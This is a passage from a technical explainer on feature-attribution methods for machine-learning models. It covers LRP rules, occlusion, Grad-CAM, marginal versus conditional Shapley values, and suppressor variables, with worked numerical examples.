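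The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the inputs receive 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. A common remedy, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.5, the multiples fall to about 5 and −4.8, but they no longer add up to 1, so some relevance is lost.

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and users often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the ε-rule to the final layer of networks that classify tissue images and another rule to the convolutional layers. Two maps labelled "LRP" may come from different calculations. The choice of rule matters because the simplest version, which uses the ε-rule throughout, adds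 little to the gradient. According to Sarpong and Commey, this version reduces to the gradient times the pixel's value in a network whose units apply max(0, ·) and have no constants.

LRP scores can also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but get different LRP scores. They consider this a defect because training could arrive at either network by chance. It is less clearly a defect if the goal is to understand how one particular network computes its output.

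LRP's practical advantage is speed. In tests by Samek and colleagues on a standard image network, LRP produced 204 maps per second, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

### Occlusion and the correlation between pixels

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. The score of a patch p is

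score(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer was to the text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong internal response to something doesn't show that the decision depends on it.

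Occlusion is slow because it needs a separate run of the network for every position of the patch. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) moved a 29 × 29 pixel patch 3 pixels at a time, so each image took 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs.

Researchers cover patches instead of single pixels because images are an extreme case of correlated features. In most photographs a pixel has nearly the same colour as the pixels next to it, so anyone could guess a missing pixel from its neighbours. A network trained on such images can draw the same evidence from many pixels, so hiding one of them usually changes its output little.

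Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least five pixels in a ten-pixel line are bright, and 0 otherwise. All ten are bright. Covering any one pixel leaves nine bright, so the output doesn't change and every pixel scores 0. A patch that covers five pixels also scores 0, but one that covers six changes the output to 0 and scores 1. The output depends entirely on the line, but only a patch that covers at least six pixels shows this. The single-pixel test fails here because of an interaction in the network, the rule that any five bright pixels are enough, and not because of the correlation between pixels in the images.

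Real networks show the same dependence on patch size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that the maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports better results from patches and explains that removing one element at a time ignores how the elements depend on each other. However, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) reports a measurable effect from removing one pixel at a time, although none was expected. With such small windows, it was hard to interpret which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

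Each large patch gets a single score, so the map can't show which part of the patch mattered. If a patch covers two objects, its score combines their effects.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed region. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists black, grey, the region's average colour, a blurred copy and inpainting, in which software fills in plausible content. A grey square in a photograph is itself unusual, so if the output falls, the cause may be either the missing content or the square.

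*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* compares marginal filling-in, which ignores the surrounding pixels, with conditional filling-in, which chooses values that fit them. Marginal filling-in gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, while conditional filling-in concentrated the scores more on the object. An earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), explains that with conditional filling-in, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

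Those conditions make the maps cleaner but change what the maps mean. If the filling restores what was hidden, the output stays the same and the region scores 0, even if the network relies on it. For example, if a dog's face is hidden but its body is visible, an inpainting program may well paint the face back in.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger structures such as faces. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to recognisable parts of objects and still record where they are.

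The method first computes the gradient of the class score y^c with respect to every cell of every channel map and averages it within each channel:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y^c/∂A^k(i, j)

A^k is the map of channel k and Z is its number of cells. The average α_k is the channel's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A^k)

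Suppose the class is "tiger cat" and the image shows a cat and a dog. One channel responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.25. Over the cat, the stripe channel's value is 4 and the ear channel's is 0, so the weighted sum is 2. Over the dog, the stripe channel's value is 0 and the ear channel's is 8, so the weighted sum is −2, and the map shows 0.

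Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. But dropping them means the map shows no evidence against the class. The scores also don't add up to the output.

In the Grad-CAM paper's examples, two earlier gradient-based methods gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, while Grad-CAM highlighted a different animal for each label. Grad-CAM's maps looked much like those from occlusion but took far less computation, since the method needs only one run of the network and part of a backward pass.

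Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has a coarse grid, which is 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, so the soft edges of a Grad-CAM blob don't trace anything in the picture. A cell's value can also depend on a much larger part of the image than the square beneath it.

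Averaging the gradients loses more detail. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that a single weight per channel treats the channel as equally relevant everywhere. If the gradient is 1.96 in the one cell that contains a small tumour and 0 in the other 195, the channel's weight is only 0.01. If the gradient is positive in half the cells and equally negative in the rest, the weight is 0 and the channel disappears from the map.

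The HiResCAM variant multiplies gradients and channel values cell by cell, which avoids the averaging but keeps the coarse grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them were worse at telling classes apart. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined several layers, which raised the share of maps whose brightest point lay on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. A map can score well on this measure even if the network relied on something else in the picture.

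### Methods in current use

Grad-CAM is the most common of these methods in recent medical research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most frequently reported family of methods. In dentistry, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 36 uses of Grad-CAM among 76 uses of explanation methods. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found it in 31 of the 47 studies that explained their classifiers. Many studies use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 40 of the 213 studies it covered.

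These counts are weak evidence about fields outside medicine. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Gradients as the most widely used of the methods that follow a path from a baseline. They also name two standard methods for transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to combine information from them. One is a version of LRP, and the other, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights through the layers. Attention weights alone are a doubtful explanation of a network's decision, because quite different weights can lead to almost the same output.

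### What a bright region means

Even if a map is faithful, which researchers test separately, a bright region means something different for each method:

| Method | What a bright region means |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Small changes to these pixels would change the class score most |
| Integrated Gradients | These pixels account for much of the difference from the baseline, along the chosen path |
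| LRP | The sharing rules trace much of the output to these pixels |
| Occlusion | Covering this region with the chosen filling lowers the output a lot |
| Grad-CAM | Channels that raise the class score, on average, are active here |

Each salience map applies to one network, one image and one class. Users can make a map for any class, including one to which the network assigns a low probability, so a bright patch on a map for "pneumonia" doesn't mean that the network predicted pneumonia. Brightness is also often relative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* rescales its scores to between −1 and 1, so a viewer can't tell from the colours how large the original scores were.

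A bright region also doesn't show which property of the region mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat". The reason could be the stripes, the colour of the fur or the shape of the ears. Finding out takes another experiment, such as removing only the stripes and running the network again. Similarly, when a coarse map highlights a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, it can't show whether the network responded to the lung itself or to a drain.

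Finer maps reduce this problem but don't remove it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the damaged spots scored positive and their interiors negative, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. That is plausible, but blurring the edges and checking whether the grade changes would test it directly.

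Like other single-factor explanations, salience maps also leave out interactions, so two bright regions don't reveal whether the network needed both.

Bhati and colleagues warn that even a convincing map that highlights the relevant anatomy does not establish that the model relied on it. It can also be a mistake to dismiss a map because it highlights something that seems irrelevant. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the leaf may have contributed to the prediction.

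A region can be dark in a salience map even if the network used it. The gradient may be zero because the output is saturated, the pixels may match the baseline, or Grad-CAM may have removed evidence against the class. Occlusion can miss a region when another part of the picture provides the same evidence, as when one wheel of a car is covered but another is still visible.

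## Should a score describe the model or the data?

When two features are correlated, a model may use one and ignore the other. Researchers disagree about whether the ignored feature deserves any credit for the output. With Shapley values, its score depends on how the method fills in the features it has not yet revealed. Marginal filling-in gives the ignored feature a score of zero, so the scores describe the model, whereas conditional filling-in gives it some of the credit, so the scores also reflect the data.

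### Two value functions and one example

The two approaches define v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, as different averages:

v_marginal(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

v_conditional(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal average takes the unrevealed features, X_rest, from the whole population, while the conditional average takes them only from cases that share the revealed values, x_S. Many papers call these "interventional" and "observational", respectively. The intervention changes only the model's input, such as the income typed in for a person, and leaves the person's real income unchanged.

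Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model f = 2·x1 ignores x2. In the case to be explained, both features equal 1, so the output is 2, compared with an average output of 0.

The two versions differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not. Marginal filling-in draws x1 from all cases, so the average output is 0. Conditional filling-in draws x1 only from cases with x2 = 1, where its average is 0.8, so the average output is 1.6.

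| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| With only x1 known | 2 | 2 |
| With only x2 known | 0 | 1.6 |
| With both known | 2 | 2 |
| Score of x1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Score of x2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Under conditional filling-in, x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages 1.2. The ignored feature x2 adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.8. Both pairs of scores add up to 2.

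Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for any linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ of two standardised features with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The first term in each line is the marginal score. The second term moves credit from one feature to the other, and it is zero when the features are uncorrelated.

### Why a feature the model ignores should get zero

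Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with conditional filling-in and used the marginal kind as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number that someone enters into the model. Whatever causes what in the outside world, the entered numbers cause the output. To find out what one of them does, we should set it and leave the others as they would otherwise have been:

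E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The notation do(...), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting a variable instead of observing it. Observing x2 = 1 makes a high x1 more likely, so the expected output rises to 1.6. Setting x2 to 1 does not change x1, so the expected output stays at 0. The right-hand side of the equation is the marginal value function. On this view, attempts to improve Shapley software with better conditional estimates make it worse.

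Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the requirement as an axiom they call Dummy, under which a feature that the model never refers to should get zero. The null-player axiom concerns v(S) and not the model, so it doesn't imply Dummy. In the example, x2 raises the conditional v from 0 to 1.6 when it comes first, so it isn't a null player, and its score of 0.8 breaks none of the Shapley axioms.

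Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling-in gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could lead someone to believe that a model uses a feature when it does not.

A feature's conditional score can also have the opposite sign to its effect on the output. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model f = 100x + y and data in which (x, y) is equally often (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output. But when x is 1, the conditional score of y is about −8 if y is 1 and about +16 if y is 0, because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1 and is therefore a sign of a high output. Someone who used these scores to decide how to raise the output would choose y = 0, which lowers it.

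Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests with linear models on artificial data and smartphone measurements of people's movements. Marginal scores came closer to the correct contributions. This is weak evidence, because they defined the correct contribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the same as the marginal score for a linear model.

### Why only realistic inputs should count

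Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take a different view of what it means to know only some of the features. They want v(S) to be as close as possible to the model's output given the known values. If closeness is measured by squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. When only x2 = 1 is known, that average is 1.6, and guessing 0 would waste the information. They note that, by this standard, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

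Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object mainly to the inputs that marginal filling-in creates. Cases with x1 = 1 have an average x2 of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. An x2 of −2 is 4.7 standard deviations below that average, and fewer than two in a million such cases have an x2 of −2 or less. Marginal filling-in draws x2 from the whole population, so about one draw in 44 is that low. The model 2·x1 is unaffected because it ignores x2. A neural network trained on the same data could output almost anything for such inputs, because its training included no cases like them.

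To measure how often marginal filling-in leads to wrong explanations, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. They trained a detector that classified every case correctly and counted an explanation as right if the first five features got the five highest scores. With marginal filling-in, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling-in led to far fewer errors.

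The test somewhat favours conditional filling-in, since these cases are outliers because they break the correlations in the data. But it also showed that mixing the values of ordinary cases produced new outliers, which should concern both sides. As a result, the detector's outputs during the marginal calculation followed a very different pattern from its outputs on real data.

The argument from realistic inputs is most persuasive when features are nearly identical. Consider three models, all explained at (1, 1), with the score of x1 first and that of x2 second:

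| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional, correlation 0.8 | Conditional, correlation near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2·x2 | 0, 2 | 0.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the outputs of 2·x1 and 2·x2 has a standard deviation of 1.26. This falls to 0.28 at 0.99 and to 0.03 at 0.9999. As the correlation approaches 1, the three models become indistinguishable on real data. Their marginal scores still differ, while their conditional scores all approach (1, 1). Frye and colleagues consider this a strength of conditional scores, since models that behave identically on the data get identical explanations.

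Whether it is useful for a score to distinguish between correlated features depends on whether the correlation will last. If x2 is a shortcut, such as the scanner code on a hospital's X-rays, the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 will behave very differently at another hospital. A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know which feature the model uses, and only the marginal scores show this.

Frye and colleagues show that if a model has learned the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) equals the probability of the outcome given the known features, so the model's conditional scores depend only on the data and not on how the model works. They checked this with a model that predicts whether people have taken LSD from whether they have taken ten other drugs. They retrained the model on all 1,024 subsets of the features to measure how much accuracy each feature adds on average, and the original model's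 conditional scores agreed with the results. The original version of TreeSHAP gave scores closer to the marginal ones.

Marginal scores can't be read as each feature's share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues calculated these shares by averaging marginal scores over data on abalone, a kind of shellfish, in which four weight and three length measurements are tightly correlated. One share was large and negative, as though the feature made the model worse.

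### How serious the problem of unrealistic inputs is

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two a catch-22. They argue against marginal filling-in by citing work by Hooker and Mentch, later published with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. In Kumar and colleagues' summary, permutation importance depends heavily on how a model extrapolates to the unlikely combinations that shuffling creates, which has little to do with what it learned from the data. Marginal Shapley scores have the same problem. According to the subtitle of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's paper, variable importance "requires at least one more model", which could be a model of how the features depend on each other or a classifier retrained without the feature.

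Some combinations of feature values are impossible by definition. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model with features for age and for holding a driver's licence, where marginal filling-in can produce licensed drivers below the legal age. Kumar and colleagues mention features that developers compute from other features, such as x3 = x1·x2. Replacing x3 while keeping x1 and x2 almost always produces an input in which x3 no longer equals x1·x2.

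A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally in real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so the scores make the models look fair. Marginal filling-in fails here even by its own standard, because the models do use the forbidden feature in real decisions.

Rozenfeld replies that the underlying definition is sound and that these are practical problems, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly. He says better data or models can at least partly fix them. This is a fair defence of marginal scores for a linear model, which extrapolates predictably. It is less convincing for a neural network that somebody else trained, because the person reading the scores usually can't check what the network does far from the data.

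### Credit for unused features

Rozenfeld's own objection to conditional filling-in is that it treats correlation as causation. When x1 comes first, it gets credit for everything x2 would have indicated, as if x1 caused x2. When x2 comes first, the roles reverse. The final score averages these two contradictory causal assumptions, both of which may be false. The objection is valid against anyone who reads the scores as causal effects, but Frye and colleagues describe them as measuring how much the model depends on the information in each feature, without claiming anything about causes.

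Even on that reading, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores, although it adds no information. If the analyst adds x3, a copy of x2, to the worked example, the conditional score of x1 falls from 1.2 to 0.93, and x2 and x3 get 0.53 each. The model still uses only x1, but the two unused features together now get more than half of the credit. The marginal scores remain 2 for x1 and 0 for the unused features.

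In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw a similar effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit even though the model had no access to it, and the other features' shares fell.

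Conditional scores are useful for finding proxies, which are features that stand in for another feature. In redlining, for example, lenders turned people down because of their neighbourhood, which stood in for race. A model could do the same without race among its inputs. Race would then have a marginal score of zero but could have a large conditional score.

Frye and colleagues showed the risk with US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex was zero. A network can make the same predictions without using the sex feature by inferring sex from other features, such as an entry of "husband" or "wife". The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

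Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal score hides a bias that both networks share. The zero correctly describes the sex entry, because changing only that entry has almost no effect on the second network, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that men and women get similar predictions. A conditional score for sex is also ambiguous, because it will be above zero whenever the model relies on anything that differs between men and women, including features that are legitimate for the purpose. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but it can't establish that the model discriminates. Chen and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature, can also find proxies.

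### A loan model and a search for genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind of filling-in is right in general, and they support this with one case for each.

In the first example, applicants refused by a bank want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear method of estimating probabilities, to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and, in that order, replaced the values of up to ten features with the population average, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ranking.

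The result was almost guaranteed because, for a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average. In the worked example, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, while setting x2 to 0 doesn't change the output, even though x2 has a conditional score of 0.8. The test shows that conditional scores are a poor guide to changing a model's output, but it doesn't show whether a real applicant could change one feature without affecting the others, or whether the change would make them more likely to repay.

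The second case is a search for genes that affect how a blood cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which may include a gene that affects the response.

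Conditional scores return some credit to the dropped genes. At every cutoff, the top of the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the top of the marginal ranking, and both contained more than a random ordering. Conditional scores are better here because the researcher wants to learn about the disease and uses the model only for that purpose.

But Chen and colleagues also got similarly good results with marginal scores by using an Elastic Net, a related model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. So the second case is evidence for spreading credit among correlated genes, but only weak evidence for doing so through the explanation method. Both models were linear, and it is unclear how well the finding applies to neural networks.

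Chen and colleagues prefer marginal scores for most applications of explainable AI, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a variant that fills in unrevealed features from one chosen baseline applicant. If the baseline applicant is the same age as the refused applicant, age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

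### Leaving out the impossible inputs

Some researchers try to keep the marginal definition while avoiding unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which uses marginal filling-in but averages only over inputs in a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

In practice, a second classifier predicts whether an input is realistic enough to belong to Z. If this classifier works well, it protects the scores against attacks like the one by Slack and colleagues.

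The restriction again gives some credit to features the model doesn't use. In the worked example, let Z contain the inputs whose x1 is within 1.2 (two conditional standard deviations) of the value predicted from x2. Knowing that x2 = 1 then rules out very low values of x1, so the average output rises from 0 to about 1. The scores are about 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, between the marginal and conditional results. A narrower region would exclude more unrealistic inputs but move the scores further from the marginal ones.

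*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) excludes only combinations of feature values that break a definite rule, such as that a person's age determines their life stage. The software finds these rules in the structure of the database or in the data. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old is refused a loan, and KernelSHAP ranks life stage as the main reason, with a score of 0.23. It calculates that score by running the model on inputs such as a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage. With RelShap, life stage scores zero and age ranks first.

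They also built a test model whose output on valid inputs depends only on whether age is above 50. On inputs where age and life stage conflict, it adds an amount that depends on life stage. They measured how often each method broke the rule:

| Method | Feature subsets that led to a broken rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional filling-in, with estimated distributions | 4.8% |
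| RelShap | 0% |

As the added amount grew, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age more often, while RelShap always ranked age first. Lee and colleagues designed this model to react to impossible inputs, so the test shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. They also count it as an error when conditional filling-in ranks life stage first, but that approach is meant to give life stage some credit, because knowing that someone is "young" tells you they are under 50.

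Impossible inputs are common in practice. Across nine datasets, Lee and colleagues found that an average of 64% to 74% of feature subsets led to a broken rule, depending on the sampling method. Their remedy depends on the rules being right, and they acknowledge that rules inferred from a small dataset can be spurious. It also doesn't address ordinary correlation, because a correlation of 0.8 is a tendency and not a rule. An input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −2 would still count as valid.

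### Estimating conditional scores

Conditional filling-in requires knowing how the unrevealed features vary for every possible set of revealed values. The obvious method is to average over past cases with the same values, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when each of a person's values is unique in the data. Revealing any one value then leaves only that person's own record, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. They also tried counting near matches, but the scores changed with how near a match had to be.

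Other methods replace the missing matches with assumptions or extra training. Aas and colleagues estimate the distributions, for example by assuming that the features are jointly normal or by giving more weight to similar cases. Frye and colleagues train a neural network either to generate plausible values for the unrevealed features or to predict the model's output directly from the revealed ones. Taufiq and colleagues object that the second kind of network is harder to train than the model it is meant to explain. Any error in these estimates affects the scores, and a reader can't distinguish it from a real effect.

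Gnasso adds confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimates are. The method measures importance across a whole dataset by using the value function

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ]

so a feature scores highly if knowing it brings the conditional guess v(S) closer to the model's actual output. One of Gnasso's simulations is close to the worked example, with f = 2·x1 + x3 and a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2. The conditional importance is 2.72 for x1 and 1.28 for x2, compared with 4 and 0 under marginal filling-in. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the conditional method found x2 significant every time, and the marginal method did so in 5% of them.

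The intervals are least reliable where the two approaches differ most. They should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in this simulation they did so only 77% of the time for x1 and 70% for x2. In a separate simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the rates were 73% and 68%, and more data did not raise them. Gnasso recommends giving a group of features one joint score when their correlation is about 0.9 or higher.

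With conditional filling-in, a feature can be significant only because it is correlated with features the model uses. All eight features were significant in each of two real datasets, on concrete strength and California house prices, but this doesn't show that the models use all eight.

Most users rely on their software's default instead of consciously making this choice. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute marginal scores by default, and Janzing and colleagues note that TreeSHAP's default changed in line with their argument. According to Gnasso, the shapr package, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, computes conditional scores, and the newer xplainfi package offers both. Two analysts who explain the same model, one with TreeSHAP and the other with shapr, can therefore disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use matters, even if neither has made a mistake.

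## The view that importance depends on causes

Marginal and conditional filling-in can both give a high score to a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin, including Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and Jörg Martin, therefore argue that nobody can safely interpret a score computed from a model and its data alone. A feature can improve predictions by carrying information about the outcome or by helping the model remove noise from another feature, and telling these apart requires knowing which variables cause which.

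### Suppressors and colliders

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading can be worrying in a young patient and ordinary in an old one. A good model corrects for this. Age is then a suppressor, which means it is useful only for removing noise from the blood pressure reading.

If the disease raises blood pressure, blood pressure has two causes, age and the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Age and the disease are unrelated in the whole population, but they are related among people with the same blood pressure. A young person with a high reading is more likely to be ill than an old person with the same reading, because age doesn't explain the young person's reading. This effect, called collider bias, is why a suppressor is useful to a model.

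A confounder causes both a feature and the outcome, which creates an association between them in the data. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark printed over the object in a photograph. If the watermark is equally common in every class, it could act as a suppressor, because a network has to discount it to recognise the object. If it appears mostly in one class, it is a shortcut. A salience map may highlight the watermark in either case.

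Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. The outcome y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x2 is noise that is independent of y, and x1 = y − x2. The model f = x1 + x2 recovers y exactly. If x2 is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the best model that uses only x1 is right 69% of the time, and a model that uses only x2 does no better than guessing. Now take a case with y = 1 and x2 = 3, so that x1 = −2:

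| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| With only x1 known | −2 | −0.46 |
| With only x2 known | 3 | 0 |
| With both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| Score of x2 | 3 | 0.73 |

Marginal filling-in gives the highest score to x2, the uninformative feature, and counts x1, the informative one, as evidence against the right answer. Conditional filling-in gives x2 no credit when it comes first. But when x1 = −2, y is −1 in 73% of cases, so x1 alone points to the wrong answer, and adding x2 raises the output from −0.46 to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives x2 almost three quarters of the credit.

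In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the credit that many methods assign to a similar pair of features. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence and both kinds of Shapley value all give the suppressor some credit. The methods that give it none use how each feature varies with the output across the data. The simplest of these, called Pattern, scores a linear model's features by their covariance with its output. In the example above, that covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

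The weights of a linear model mislead in the same way. Both weights in the example are 1, although only one feature is informative. If x1 and x2 were independent, the same weights would mean the model was adding up two pieces of evidence, so the weights alone can't show which situation applies. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) raised the problem for brain imaging. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, but a large weight may only mark a place whose signal helps cancel noise from elsewhere. Models with few non-zero weights have the same problem, because the best of them may need to keep a suppressor. This weakens the case for replacing neural networks with models that people can supposedly read directly.

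### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for scores, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a non-zero score only to features that are associated with the outcome:

score of xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The rule works in only one direction. A feature associated with the outcome can still score zero, for instance because the model ignores it.

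Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of explanation all depend on this property. A doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may reject a model that works well. In a hiring model, a high score for sex could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it is correcting another feature, such as a test result that differs between the sexes for reasons unrelated to job performance.

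Acting on a suppressor's score can fail too. In the two-feature example, if someone lowers x2 from 3 to 0 in the real world, x1 rises from −2 to 1 and the output is still 1. The output changes only if someone enters a new x2 into the model and leaves x1 unchanged. Haufe and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

Taken literally, though, the property is too strict for some interactions. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y be their product. Neither feature alone is associated with y, so the property requires both to score zero, although together they determine y. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) also use a product of two features to argue that testing each feature separately isn't enough. They want a method that accounts for the other features without introducing collider bias.

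### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who has a blood glucose test for diabetes but ignores the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading follows the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise the reading, so glucose is a collider and breakfast is a suppressor.

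Suppose a patient has a reading of 140 after a breakfast containing 85 grams of carbohydrates. The formula implies a probability of diabetes of 0.15 when neither fact is known, 0.61 given only the reading, 0.15 given only breakfast, and 0.21 given both. Adding breakfast first leaves the probability unchanged, while adding it second lowers the probability by 0.41, so its conditional score is −0.20. The score is negative only because a large breakfast makes the high reading less alarming, but someone could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

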